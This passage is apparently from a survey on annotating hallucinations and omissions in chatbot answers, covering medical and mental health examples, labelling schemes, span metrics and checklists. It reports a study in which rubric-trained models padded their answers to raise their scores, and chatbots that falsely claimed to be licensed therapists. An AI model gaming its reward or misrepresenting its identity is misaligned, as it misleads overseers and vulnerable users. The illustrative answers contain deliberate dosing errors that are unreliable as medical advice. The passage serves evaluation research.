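In medicine, *CuraView* (2026) came close to testing whether a detector trained on generated hallucinations also works on real ones. It ran such a detector on 25 discharge summaries written by Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and the detector flagged 45 of 154 sentences. No physician checked the results, so we don't know how many of the flags were real errors or how many errors the detector missed. If clinicians had labeled all 154 sentences, the study would have included a small test of transfer to real errors.

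In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) combined created and natural errors in one legal dataset. They altered citations in half of 1,000 excerpts from real court briefs. They then added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided, because misrepresenting a case is the hardest kind of error to insert convincingly. They checked all 300 by hand and found 42 correct. They used the dataset to test detectors, not to train them. The created errors are in passages of legal argument and the natural ones are in standalone statements, so a difference in detectors' scores on the two could come from the format.

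In finance, *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) argues that HaluEval-style errors are the wrong ones to train on. According to the paper, real financial systems fail by making calculation errors or matching a figure to the wrong item, not by inventing odd sentences. Its training data was therefore built to imitate those failures. This is sensible, but the imitations need testing against natural errors just as much as HaluEval does.

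The best template for the test comes from a more technical field. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied language models that turn a description of a business problem into equations and code. Under one protocol, experts prepared 484 clean examples, 1,266 with inserted errors and 6,292 ordinary model outputs labelled for natural errors. A detector made of several cooperating agents did better than a simpler one on all three sets. Results on the inserted errors therefore correctly predicted which detector would do better on natural ones, though with only two detectors that could be luck. Li and colleagues did not train either detector on the inserted errors. Doing so would require some clean examples rewritten by the process that inserted the errors, but no new expert labels for the natural outputs.

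## What annotators should mark in an answer

Dataset builders have to decide what annotators record about each error, whether the error is natural or created. An annotator can label the whole answer, each sentence, each claim or the exact words that are wrong, and can also note the type of error. These decisions limit what anyone can measure with the dataset, and they change detectors' scores even when the answers and the detectors stay the same.

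### One answer labelled in four ways

Suppose a user asks how to take paracetamol, and a chatbot answers from a patient leaflet:

This sample chatbot answer contains errors for annotators to mark, including an unsafe dosing interval: "Paracetamol relieves pain and lowers a fever. Adults can take one or two 500 mg tablets every two hours, up to eight in 24 hours. A 2019 Oxford trial found that it works twice as fast with orange juice."

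The leaflet gives four hours as the shortest gap between doses, and the chatbot made up the trial. The rest of the answer matches the leaflet. Annotators could label it in any of these ways (a span is a continuous stretch of text):

| Unit | Label | What it can measure | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Contains a hallucination | How many answers contain an error | No record of where the errors are, or how many |
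| Sentence | Second and third sentences faulty | Roughly where errors occur | Condemns the correct tablet dose along with the wrong gap |
| Claim | Leaflet supports four of six claims | How much of an answer is right | Someone has to split every answer into claims |
| Span | "every two hours" and the whole third sentence | Exactly where errors occur | Annotators choose different boundaries |

A single label for the whole answer is the quickest to give, and it is enough for estimating prevalence. But it doesn't distinguish an answer with some false statements from one in which every statement is false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two biographies that would get the same yes-or-no label, although a reliable source supports 66.7% of the claims in one and 10% of those in the other.

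Whole-answer labels also give a detector credit when it flags a bad answer for the wrong reason, such as the 500 mg tablets in the paracetamol answer. On RAGTruth, detectors score much lower when they have to locate the hallucinated words. When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to list the hallucinated spans in each text, its F1 was 0.63 for whole texts but 0.28 for the characters it marked. A small model that Kovács and Recski (2025) trained on the same dataset in *LettuceDetect* fell from 0.79 to 0.59. Some of this drop comes from differences over where an error begins and ends, not from detectors flagging the wrong thing.

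Labelling whole sentences is a compromise, but many sentences are only partly right. Min and colleagues found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, as the second sentence about paracetamol does. Nobody can later tell from a sentence label which words were wrong. *CORTEX* (2026) needed word-level labels but had a dataset with only sentence labels, so it treated every word of a faulty sentence as hallucinated. In the paracetamol answer, that would mark all 18 words of the second sentence as hallucinated, although replacing one of them would correct it.

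Claims avoid this problem. Min and colleagues split each biography into short statements that contain one piece of information each, and scored it as

score = supported claims ÷ all claims

The paracetamol answer contains six claims: the drug relieves pain, it lowers a fever, a dose is one or two tablets, doses can be two hours apart, the daily limit is eight tablets, and a trial found a benefit from orange juice. The leaflet supports four of them, so the score is 67%. If an annotator split the last claim in two (there was a trial, and orange juice speeds up the drug), the score would fall to 57% even though the answer had not changed. Belikova and Rykov therefore warn against comparing claim-level results from studies that split answers differently.

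The score also gives every claim equal weight, so the claim giving a dangerous gap between doses counts no more than the one about orange juice. Judging claims separately can also hide errors in how they fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) examines biographies that combine facts about different people with the same name. Each fact may be true of somebody, so the paper's annotators first had to group the facts by person.

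Labelling claims is expensive. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each, and each biography cost $4 to label, even though a language model had drafted the split into claims. Software can also check the claims. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), an automatic checker called SAFE agreed with human annotators on 84% of claims. It cost $0.49 and took nearly half an hour per biography.

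Marking spans costs about as much as marking claims. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, paid annotators $3.50 per answer to mark the wrong words, name the type of error and suggest a correction, which took about ten minutes. Spans can show patterns that coarser labels hide. For example, Niu and colleagues found that hallucinations in answers and news summaries cluster towards the end. Software can also turn spans into sentence or answer labels. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* counted every RAGTruth answer with at least one marked span as hallucinated.

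### Beyond yes or no

A yes or no label treats a wrong dose, an invented trial and a harmless addition as the same thing. RAGTruth's annotators instead recorded how each span relates to the supplied text. A conflict contradicts the text, while baseless information goes beyond it. Either can be evident or subtle, depending on how much interpretation it takes to recognise:

| RAGTruth label | Supplied text | Model's text |
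|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The best ultrasound pictures come at 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy | The best pictures come at 20 to 32 weeks |
| Subtle conflict | The law bars "disparaging" trademarks | The law bars "disqualified" trademarks |
| Evident baseless information | A couple divorced in 1968 | They divorced but later reconciled |
| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions |

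Scoring a detector separately on each of these types can reveal a weakness that an overall score hides. The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) found 88% of the characters in evident baseless information in RAGTruth's answers to questions, but only 14% of those in evident conflicts. Conflicts account for 7.5% of the hallucinated characters in those answers, so its overall recall would still be about 83%. In the paracetamol answer, such a detector would probably catch the mention of orange juice and miss the wrong gap between doses.

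Niu and colleagues also had annotators flag spans that might be true but were not in the supplied text. These make up 13.5% of all marked spans and 29% of those in answers to questions. The flag lets users of the dataset exclude such spans if they care more about whether an answer is true than whether it stays within the supplied text.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead classified hallucinations by whether a reader would mind them. Annotators marked spans in 660 news and encyclopedia-style summaries by ten models. They labelled a span "benign" if it was clearly a hallucination but was supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it. They labelled it "questionable" if people could reasonably disagree about whether it was a hallucination. All other hallucinations were "unwanted", and either contradicted the passage (intrinsic)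 or added something that was neither supported by the passage nor true (extrinsic).

The models' ranking depends on which of these labels count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth when Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted hallucinations, which appeared in 49% of its summaries. It tied for seventh when they also counted questionable and benign ones, which raised the rate to 84%. These rates are high partly because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which detectors disagreed. The questionable and benign labels also made annotation less consistent, and the researchers acknowledge that the labels need better definitions.

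The most detailed of these schemes is the one in FavaBench, the dataset that Mishra and colleagues built by checking answers against the web. It has six types, illustrated with statements about the footballer Lionel Messi:

- Entity: one name, date or similar item is wrong, as when his birthday moves from 24 June to 12 June.
- Relation: the connection is wrong, as in "Messi acquired PSG", the club that signed him.
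- Sentence: the whole statement is false, such as that he never captained Argentina.
- Invented: the thing does not exist, such as his "famous airplane kick".
- Subjective: an opinion appears as fact, such as that he is the best player in the world.
- Unverifiable: nobody can find evidence either way, such as that he sings to his family.

The type of error suggests how to fix it. An editor can usually correct an entity or relation error by changing a few words, but has to delete an invention. But the extra detail makes labelling harder. Pairs of annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% of the time on its exact type.

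### Why the categories do not match exactly

Someone who wants to combine datasets has to translate between these schemes. Applying their definitions to the two errors about paracetamol, and to two further statements it might have contained, gives roughly this:

| Statement | RAGTruth | FaithBench | FavaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses can be two hours apart | Evident conflict | Unwanted, intrinsic | Entity |
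| A 2019 trial tested orange juice | Evident baseless information | Unwanted, extrinsic | Invented |
| Americans call the drug acetaminophen (true, but not in the leaflet) | Baseless information, possibly true | Benign | No error |
| Paracetamol is the best painkiller | Subtle baseless information | Questionable or unwanted | Subjective |

The conflict categories in FavaBench and RAGTruth match fairly well as a group, but FavaBench divides conflicts by how much of the sentence is wrong, while RAGTruth divides them by how obvious they are. A team can't convert labels from one scheme to the other without rereading the text.

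Baseless information is harder to translate between schemes because they check answers against different evidence. The third statement is an error only if annotators check it against the leaflet alone. The schemes also disagree when the source is wrong. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage containing the false claim that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless contradicts the passage, so it would be a conflict under RAGTruth's definitions, but FavaBench's annotators would find nothing wrong. In FaithBench it could be benign because it is true, even though it contradicts the passage as an intrinsic hallucination does.

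Belikova and Rykov call such correspondences between datasets' categories "many-to-many". Merging datasets by matching category names would therefore mix different kinds of error. Reducing the categories to yes-or-no labels doesn't solve the problem, because a true addition would still be labelled positive in one dataset and negative in another.

### Where an error begins and ends

In the paracetamol answer, one annotator might mark "two", another "every two hours", and a third the whole clause. All three have found the same error, but a detector's score depends on whose marks serve as the reference and on how the metric compares them. Belikova and Rykov tested several metrics, of which three show the main differences:

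- Exact-match F1 counts a predicted span as correct only if it starts and ends in the same places as a reference span.
- Character F1 ignores the division into spans and calculates precision and recall over single characters.
- Span Coverage F1, which they propose, counts a predicted span as correct if it lies entirely within a reference span. Precision is the share of predicted spans that do so, and recall is the share of reference spans with at least one predicted span inside them.

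Suppose the reference is "every two hours", which has 15 characters including spaces. The scores for four possible predictions are:

| Predicted span | Exact-match F1 | Character F1 | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "every two hours" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "two hours" | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| "500 mg tablets every two hours" | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| "t" (from "two") | 0 | 0.13 | 1 |

For "two hours", all nine predicted characters are in the reference, so character precision is 1. Recall is 9 ÷ 15, or 0.6, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.6 ÷ 1.6 = 0.75.

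In the last row, a detector gets a perfect Span Coverage F1 by marking a single letter of each error, although a reader couldn't tell from one letter what was wrong. When Belikova and Rykov tried this on real annotations, the single letters covered 3.1% of the marked text on average. Span Coverage F1 was 1.000 and character F1 was 0.057. They recommend reporting their metric alongside one that measures overlap.

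Belikova and Rykov studied how much boundaries vary in the English test set of Mu-SHROOM, a collection of model answers in which several people marked the hallucinations in each one. It has 154 answers and 1,665 sets of marks, or about 11 per answer. They compared every two annotators who had both marked something in the same answer but had not marked exactly the same text. In 1,403 of these 6,280 pairs (22.3%), one annotator's marks lay within the other's and formed the same number of separate spans. These annotators had apparently found the same content but drawn wider or narrower boundaries around it. The other 77.7% of pairs differed in some other way, so a clearer rule about boundaries would settle only part of the disagreement.

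Belikova and Rykov then treated each annotator in turn as if they were a detector and scored their marks against everyone else's. They used two references: the characters that a majority of the others had marked, and the characters that at least one of them had marked. Mu-SHROOM's organisers build their own references in much the same way, according to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025). The third column of scores covers 376 cases in which the annotator's marks were narrower than the wider reference and lay entirely within it:

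| Metric | Marked by a majority | Marked by anyone | Narrower marks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.605 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

In the last column, the same human marks score 0.03, 0.61 or 1.00 depending on the metric. The perfect score follows from the definition of Span Coverage F1, so it isn't evidence that this metric is better. Even a careful annotator's character F1 was only about 0.65 against the majority of the others, so a detector that scores 0.59 on a similar task may not be as poor as it looks.

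Character F1 also gives long errors more weight than short ones, which is a weakness in medicine. The invented trial takes up 71 characters of the paracetamol answer, and the wrong gap, the only error likely to hurt anyone, takes up 15. A detector that found the trial and missed the gap would still have a recall of 83% and a character F1 of 0.90.

Builders can reduce the variation with a written rule. Annotators could mark the fewest words whose replacement would make the sentence true, or the whole sentence if no such replacement exists. Mishra and colleagues collected spans but scored detectors on how well they identified sentences containing a given type of error, because they considered exact boundaries too subjective.

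### What sensitive domains add

None of these schemes has a category for a chatbot that pretends to be a therapist. Hussain and colleagues' LLM judge gave a hallucination score of only 2 out of 10 both to the reply that claimed to come from a "licensed" professional and to the one that claimed experience with similar people. Those scores are reasonable on the team's scale, which measures how much of a reply is false, with 2 or 3 meaning "mostly accurate with minor unverifiable details" and 8 to 10 meaning mostly fabricated. A false claim to be licensed takes only a few words, but it may persuade a vulnerable user to trust everything that follows.

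A third case is even easier to miss. A chatbot advised a user in existential distress to reach out to a friend, a relative or a "mental health professional (like me)". Hussain and colleagues' detector had caught the first two replies, but it gave this one a hallucination probability of 0.0005. They attribute the miss to the cautious language that such a sensitive subject calls for and to a low score from the judge.

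Splitting the reply into claims might not have helped, because the false claim is only implied, in a parenthesis within otherwise sound advice. In one of their prompts for extracting checkable claims, Hussain and colleagues tell the model to ignore general advice and personal experiences. This could exclude both the implied claim and the claim to have worked with many similar people.

A separate yes or no label for false professional identity would take little effort, since annotators don't need a reference work to know that a chatbot holds no licence. In one experiment, Hussain and colleagues asked three models to score "therapist impersonation" separately from hallucination. But their dataset has only a general hallucination label, so nobody can tell from it how many of the 87 positive examples involve a false identity, or how well a detector identifies them. The instructions would also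 have to cover milder cases, such as a chatbot that claims to have had depression.

Other statements are true in general but wrong for the user. Eight paracetamol tablets a day is the limit in the leaflet, but it may be too much for someone who has just mentioned serious liver disease. An annotator who compares the answer with the leaflet alone would pass it. Annotators therefore need to see the user's whole message, and they need a label such as "unsuitable for this user", because the sentence itself is not false. (They might equally regard the problem as a missing warning.)

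The expert ratings in CounselBench suggest that labelling answers only for truth can miss many other problems. Li and colleagues had mental health professionals judge factual consistency separately from whether an answer gave advice that only a licensed professional should give. Llama 3.3 had the highest average for factual consistency, 3.70 out of 4, yet the professionals flagged such advice in 14% of their judgements of its answers. The most common problem in its low-rated answers was generalising or making assumptions without enough context.

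Severity needs its own label too. An obvious error may do less harm than a subtle one because the user is more likely to notice it, although Niu and colleagues describe evident errors as more severe. In their heart failure study, Qin and colleagues graded severity by what a patient might do after reading the answer, which is a better guide to harm. Li and colleagues thought annotators would struggle to grade unauthorised advice consistently, so they asked for a yes, a no or "I am not sure", together with the exact passage and a written reason to allow sorting by severity later. The median annotator spent about four minutes on each answer, including five other ratings.

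### Which unit for which purpose

Whole-answer labels are enough to estimate how often a chatbot errs or to test a detector that will block faulty answers. They are less informative when most answers contain some error. Mishra and colleagues found at least one hallucination in 60% to 70% of the answers from each of three models, and the share of supported claims is a better measure for comparing such models. Testing a detector that highlights errors for a clinician to correct requires labeled spans. Sentence labels work best for comparing detectors that split answers into claims differently, since all of their results can be assigned to the same sentences.

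For a new dataset in a sensitive domain, it is usually best to label every answer yes or no and to mark spans, types and severity only in the positive ones. When errors are rare, marking these details takes little extra time. If each reading takes five minutes, three annotators need about 1,100 hours in total to read the 4,418 pairs that Hussain and colleagues labelled for hallucination. Spending another five minutes each on the 87 positive examples would add 22 hours, or 2%. Splitting answers into claims would add more time, because annotators have to do it for the sound answers as well.

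An omission has no span to mark, so annotators have to label the whole answer and note what is missing.

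## How to decide that something is missing

Whether an answer omits something depends on what it should have contained, so two annotators with different ideas of a good answer can both read a reply correctly and still label it differently. Every omission label therefore relies on a standard, even if nobody wrote it down.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways researchers define a complete medical answer: it matches an expert's answer, it covers every part of the user's question, or it leaves out nothing whose absence could lead the user to an unsafe decision. These definitions can conflict. If a user asks what a drug is good for, a chatbot might describe the benefits correctly but not mention a dangerous interaction with another common medicine. That answer covers the whole question, but it is incomplete under the definition based on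 harm, which the paper adopts.

That definition suits sensitive domains, but someone still has to decide what a particular answer needed to include. Dataset builders can let the annotators decide, or they can base the requirements on an expert's answer, a list of required points, a professional guideline or a source document.

### The annotator's expectations

In both mental health studies, the annotators judged whether something was missing. Ni and colleagues gave their annotators a definition based on what one could reasonably expect an answer to include, and neither team describes a list of required content for each question. This approach needs no preparation, works for any answer, and lets annotators consider details in a user's message that nobody could have anticipated.

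However, nobody else can inspect the standard, and it may change with the annotator. When Hussain and colleagues tested people from different groups, members of the public had an average F1 of 0.667 and patients 0.623, compared with 0.426 for licensed mental health providers and 0.406 for researchers. Hussain and colleagues suggest that personal experience of mental illness helps people judge these replies. Clinicians may also have expected different things from a reply than the people whose labels they were scored against. The groups were small, and the scores do not separate omissions from hallucinations, so the cause is unclear. A written list of expected content would have helped to identify it.

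Annotators can agree that an answer is incomplete but disagree about what is missing. DeLucia and colleagues looked at medical answers that both a clinician and an LLM judge had labelled incomplete. The two fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of these cases. In one example from prenatal care, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the LLM judge flagged missing contraindications such as pre-eclampsia.

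### An expert's model answer

A reference answer makes the standard explicit, because anyone can compare a chatbot's answer with it and identify the differences. But the comparison is only as good as the reference answer, and the most detailed test of this comes from clinical notes.

Researchers commonly evaluate AI scribes by comparing their notes with a clinician's note on the same consultation. But all 98 clinicians' notes that Fox and colleagues audited differed materially from the transcripts, and the discrepancies were of four kinds:

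| Material discrepancy | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 310 | 185 |
| Error | 139 | 57 |
| Unsupported statement | 60 | 42 |
| Uncertainty turned into certainty | 57 | 36 |
| Total | 566 | 320 |

Missing facts make up more than half of the total, at about six per note in PriMock57 and four in ACI-Bench. An AI-written note that lacked the same facts would match the clinician's note and count as complete, while one that included them might lose marks for adding them.

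A language model did the audit, so these figures are not clinicians' judgements. The model successfully recovered facts that human authors had listed, which suggests that it rarely overlooks a fact, but this does not show that it can tell a material gap from a trivial one. The PriMock57 notes are also brief, and their writers may have left out many of the missing facts on purpose. The audit is good evidence that the notes are unsafe to use as an answer key, but it does not show how many of the gaps a clinician would call omissions.

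Reference answers to patients' questions can have gaps too. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, includes lists of criteria written by physicians and, for some conversations, an "ideal" answer. DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check 1,281 of the ideal answers against the criteria that earn points, and 77% were graded as meeting fewer than three quarters of them. Even an answer identical to the ideal one would therefore usually be incomplete when judged against the criteria.

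Physicians may give better answers when they have more time. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, includes a second set of answers by physicians who had ample time and free access to reference works. Under these conditions, physicians did better than in the original consultations.

Reference answers can also contain more than a user needs. For *K-QA* (2024), Manes, Ronn and colleagues had doctors at K Health, an online medical service, answer 201 questions from real patients. Other doctors divided the answers into 1,589 statements and judged 697 of them (44%) to be "nice to have". If the full answers were the standard, a chatbot could be marked down for leaving out any of these.

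### A list of required points

Manes and colleagues instead based their standard on the other 892 statements, which the doctors had labelled "must have". Six doctors wrote the answers, with unlimited time and access to medical references, and another doctor reviewed them. A separate group of six split the answers into statements, starting from GPT-4's suggestions, and discussed each statement's importance until they agreed.

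The required statements had to allow for alternatives. One question was about treating high blood pressure in people with diabetes. Doctors may prescribe either of two types of drug for this, ACE inhibitors or ARBs. The required statement was that treatment includes one or the other but not both, so an answer that recommends only ACE inhibitors does not count as omitting ARBs.

The score for an answer is

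comprehensiveness = must-have statements the answer conveys ÷ all must-have statements

The best model they tested, GPT-4 with three examples in its prompt, averaged 67.7%.

The work took about 450 hours and cost about $29,500, or nearly $150 per question. The lists can be reused for any number of answers to the same questions, and they simplify labelling because annotators only have to look for each point. When three physicians classified whether answers conveyed, contradicted or did not address 402 statements, pairs of them agreed 83.2% of the time. But each list works for only one question, and most questions users send to a chatbot are new.

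HealthBench applies the idea on a larger scale. Each criterion describes a feature of the answer and carries positive or negative points, and a grader marks it as met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Not every criterion concerns omissions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused 41,180 HealthBench criteria to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. Of these criteria, 28,962 (70%) described content the answer should show, and the rest described content to avoid.

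Applying written criteria still requires judgement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases, and in 25.8% of those concerning emergency referrals. In *MedRealMM*, physicians and a GPT-5 judge agreed less on required content than on content to avoid (0.768 against 0.920 on Gwet's AC1, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement). Part of the difficulty is deciding when an implicit mention is enough. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese successor to HealthBench, reports that some of its hard cases were plausible answers that left emergency thresholds or follow-up plans implicit.

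A list can also have omissions. *LiveMedBench* (2026), another successor, uses machine-written criteria, and two physicians who reviewed them agreed closely that they were sound (an AC1 of 0.89). But checking the points on a list doesn't show which points are missing. One remedy is to make a second list independently and compare the two. When Fox and colleagues did this for 30 consultations, the model's lists contained 13 important facts that the human authors had left out of theirs.

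### Guidelines and source documents

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians chose and weighted the points without a transparent reason for ranking one above another. *GAPS* takes its own criteria from clinical guidelines, where a reader can trace each point to published evidence. This traceability is the main advantage of using a guideline as the standard. A guideline also represents more than one person's opinion, and a chatbot's developer can consult it in advance.

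A guideline does not specify which of its recommendations a particular answer should include. In *Performance of large language models as an information resource* (2026), Safwan, Karam and colleagues tested chatbots on functional hypothalamic amenorrhea, a condition in which stress, undereating or heavy exercise stops menstruation. Three experts compared 93 answers with the Endocrine Society's guideline and with their own opinion. They rated each as accurate and complete, accurate but incomplete, or inaccurate, and a fourth settled disagreements. Of the 78 accurate answers, 17 were incomplete because they lacked clinically important details.

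The experts still had to decide which "key clinical elements" each question called for, so the standard depended partly on their expectations. The three-way scale also hides some omissions, because an answer with both a false statement and a missing warning counts only as inaccurate. A dataset that covers both errors needs a separate label for each.

A source document gives annotators a more definite list of candidates, but Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a good clinical note may leave out some of what the patient and doctor said. Their model listed an average of 42.4 required facts per consultation, while human authors listed 24.1. After another step separated core facts from background, the averages for different groups of consultations fell to between 24.8 and 32.6. Even with a complete source, someone has to decide which facts matter, either by judging each one or, as in OmitEHR,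 by learning from past summaries.

Most chatbot answers have no transcript behind them, but annotators can use the user's message as a partial source. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which studies models' reasoning about health records rather than chatbot answers, distinguishes omission, where the reasoning leaves out important facts from the record, from incompleteness, where it contains too little to justify the conclusion. Annotators can check for omission in a similar way, for example by seeing whether a chatbot took account of a pregnancy that the user mentioned. Whether the answer should have included a crisis line is a different kind of question, which they cannot answer from the message alone.

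### Grading how much an omission matters

Any of these standards can produce a long list of missing points, most of them harmless. Builders therefore need to have the points graded by importance, and graders don't do this consistently without instructions. Fox and colleagues had two successive models from one family grade the same 171 details from consultations as critical, supporting or peripheral. The models gave the same grade 66% of the time, but their kappa of 0.177 implies that they would have agreed about 59% of the time by chance. Of the 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

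The researchers then wrote a rubric, or set of grading instructions, with examples and four steps to apply in order:

1. If a competent doctor might act differently because of the error, it is critical.
2. If the error removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk, it is also critical.
3. If it materially weakens the note as a record, it is supporting.
4. Otherwise it is peripheral.

For example, a missing drug allergy is critical. The fact that a patient lives alone is supporting if no immediate action depends on it, and small talk is peripheral. Graders who can't decide between two grades choose the lower one.

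With this rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 details. The models and the details had also changed, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement. Fox and colleagues disclose this and report that kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56 when they used the rubric with the original, harder design, which is still far above 0.177. The rubric also made the models stricter. One model family graded 51% of 472 details as critical without it and 64% with it. This shift would change any omission rate that includes only critical facts.

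Two clinicians later checked the rubric on findings from a related study of commercial scribes. A clinician with no other role in the research agreed with the rubric-based grade on 9 of 12 findings, and a physician author agreed on 16 of 20. No grades differed by more than one step, but on a three-step scale this only means that neither clinician confused critical findings with peripheral ones. The two also graded different findings, and one tended to grade higher than the rubric and the other lower, so the check provides little evidence of how well clinicians would agree with each other.

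There is less evidence on grading importance in answers to questions. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), GPT-4o and a medical student each labelled 293 statements from expert answers as essential or optional, and agreed on 80.9% (kappa 0.554). For the MedExpert dataset, clinicians graded the omissions in 540 chatbot answers on mental health and prenatal care as mild, moderate, severe or life-threatening. DeLucia and colleagues, who use this dataset, ignore the mild omissions because they require no action, and so count 34% of the answers as incomplete. Recording the grade lets later users of the dataset choose a different cut-off.

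### A worked checklist

Suppose a user who has taken 100 mg of sertraline, a common antidepressant, every day for a year now feels well and asks whether they can just stop. The checklist below is an illustration, and clinicians would have to review it before anyone used it to label real answers. It adapts the grades above, so a point is required if leaving it out could change what the user does or remove a safety net.

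The first answer has 48 words: "Please don't stop suddenly. Talk first to the person who prescribed it, who will probably lower your dose in steps. You may feel dizzy or sick as you cut down. Tell them if your low mood comes back, and get emergency help if you think about harming yourself."

The second answer has 85 words: "It's great that you feel better! Sertraline raises the level of serotonin in the brain, which needs time to adjust, so it is best to lower the dose gradually. How long that takes depends on your dose and on how long you have been taking it. Choose a calm time at work and at home, keep a diary of how you feel, and look after yourself with exercise, regular meals and plenty of sleep. Your doctor can help you make a plan that suits you."

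| Point | Grade | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to the prescriber before stopping | Required | Yes | Only hinted at |
| Lower the dose gradually | Required | Yes | Yes |
| Withdrawal symptoms, such as dizziness, are possible | Required | Yes | No |
| Depression can return, so report a drop in mood | Required | Yes | No |
| Get urgent help for thoughts of self-harm | Required | Yes | No |
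| The pace depends on the dose and length of treatment | Useful | No | Yes |
| A calm period is a better time to start | Useful | No | Yes |
| How sertraline affects the brain | Optional | No | Yes |
| Keep a diary of symptoms | Optional | No | Yes |

The first answer has no omission. The second has at least three, but an annotator without a list might well pass it because it is friendly, broadly accurate and full of advice. If all nine points counted equally, each answer would score five out of nine, and the second would score higher if the annotator accepted its hint about the doctor. The builders therefore need a rule for hints, and a sensible one for safety advice is that the answer must be clear enough for the user to act on. A user could not tell from "Your doctor can help" that they should wait for that conversation before changing the dose.

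They also need a rule for turning points into a label. DeLucia and colleagues treat a HealthBench answer as complete if it meets at least 75% of the criteria. By that rule, an answer with every required point except the advice about self-harm would score 80% and pass. A safer rule is to label an answer positive for omission if any required point is missing. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) applies a similarly strict rule to errors, giving a score of zero to any answer that contains a safety-critical one.

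Under a strict rule, where an answer fails if it lacks any required point, the omission rate depends on how many points are on the list. If a chatbot includes each required point 95% of the time, independently of the others, 23% of its answers will lack at least one point from a list of five. With a list of 12, the figure is 46%. Two teams could therefore report very different omission rates for the same chatbot because one listed more points as essential.

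The list also depends on the user. Someone who had taken sertraline for only two days would hardly need a warning about withdrawal, while someone who mentioned a pregnancy would need advice specific to it. Builders can write a core list for each type of question and have annotators adjust it before they see the chatbot's answer, which may otherwise influence what they think it should have contained.

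### Whether checklists reward long answers

One objection to such lists is that a chatbot can satisfy them by mentioning everything. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some support for this objection. As researchers trained a model to meet written criteria, the average length of its answers rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers tended to meet more of the criteria for including content, but length had almost no relationship with whether answers met the criteria for leaving something out. These correlations are consistent with the model adding text to raise its score.

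Length alone does not raise an answer's score, however. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher because they covered more of the required points, but answer sets averaging about 520 characters did no better overall than those averaging about 230 (0.868 against 0.875). These answers were short, so the study is weaker evidence about chatbots that write several pages. In K-QA, Google's Bard wrote the longest answers, averaging 242 words, and covered 62.5% of the must-have statements, while GPT-4 with examples covered 67.7% in 133 words.

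Very short answers are at a disadvantage. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system, reports an average score of 0.47 for the system's answers below 2,000 characters and 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000. The shortest answers scored lower because they omitted required points, which a checklist should penalize.

HealthBench Professional, a later test from OpenAI, adjusts for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula as

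adjusted score = *s* − 0.0000294 × (*ℓ* − 2,000)

where *s* is the original score on a scale from 0 to 1 and *ℓ* is the answer's length in characters. An extra 1,000 characters costs about three points out of 100. KMed-31B, a medical language model whose answers averaged about 4,400 characters, lost about seven.

This is reasonable for ranking chatbots, since users have to read the answers, but it would distort omission labels. An answer that includes every required point omits nothing, however long it is, and an answer that leaves out the advice about self-harm should not earn credit for being short. For labelling, a short list of required points works better, with no credit for other points. False statements that a chatbot adds in a longer answer belong under the hallucination label. If a warning appears only at the end of a very long answer, annotators can mark it as present but hard to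 find, because a user in distress may never reach it.

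## What disagreement between annotators means

Two annotators will label some answers differently even with a checklist. Dataset builders usually report how often this happened as a single number, which is easy to misread when few answers contain errors.

### Kappa when errors are rare

Suppose two annotators check the same 1,000 answers for hallucinations. They both flag the same 10 answers, each flags 10 more that the other passes, and they both pass the remaining 970. They agree on 980 answers, or 98%.

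Much of that agreement would happen anyway, because two people who flag almost nothing will both pass most answers even if they flag at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator flagged the same number of answers but picked them at random. Each annotator flags 2% of the answers, so by chance they would both flag 0.02 × 0.02 of them and both pass 0.98 × 0.98. These add up to a *p*ₑ of 0.9608. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49.

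Now suppose that errors are common. Both annotators flag 490 answers, each flags 10 more alone, and both pass the remaining 490. They still agree on 98% of answers, but chance agreement is only 0.5, so kappa is 0.96.

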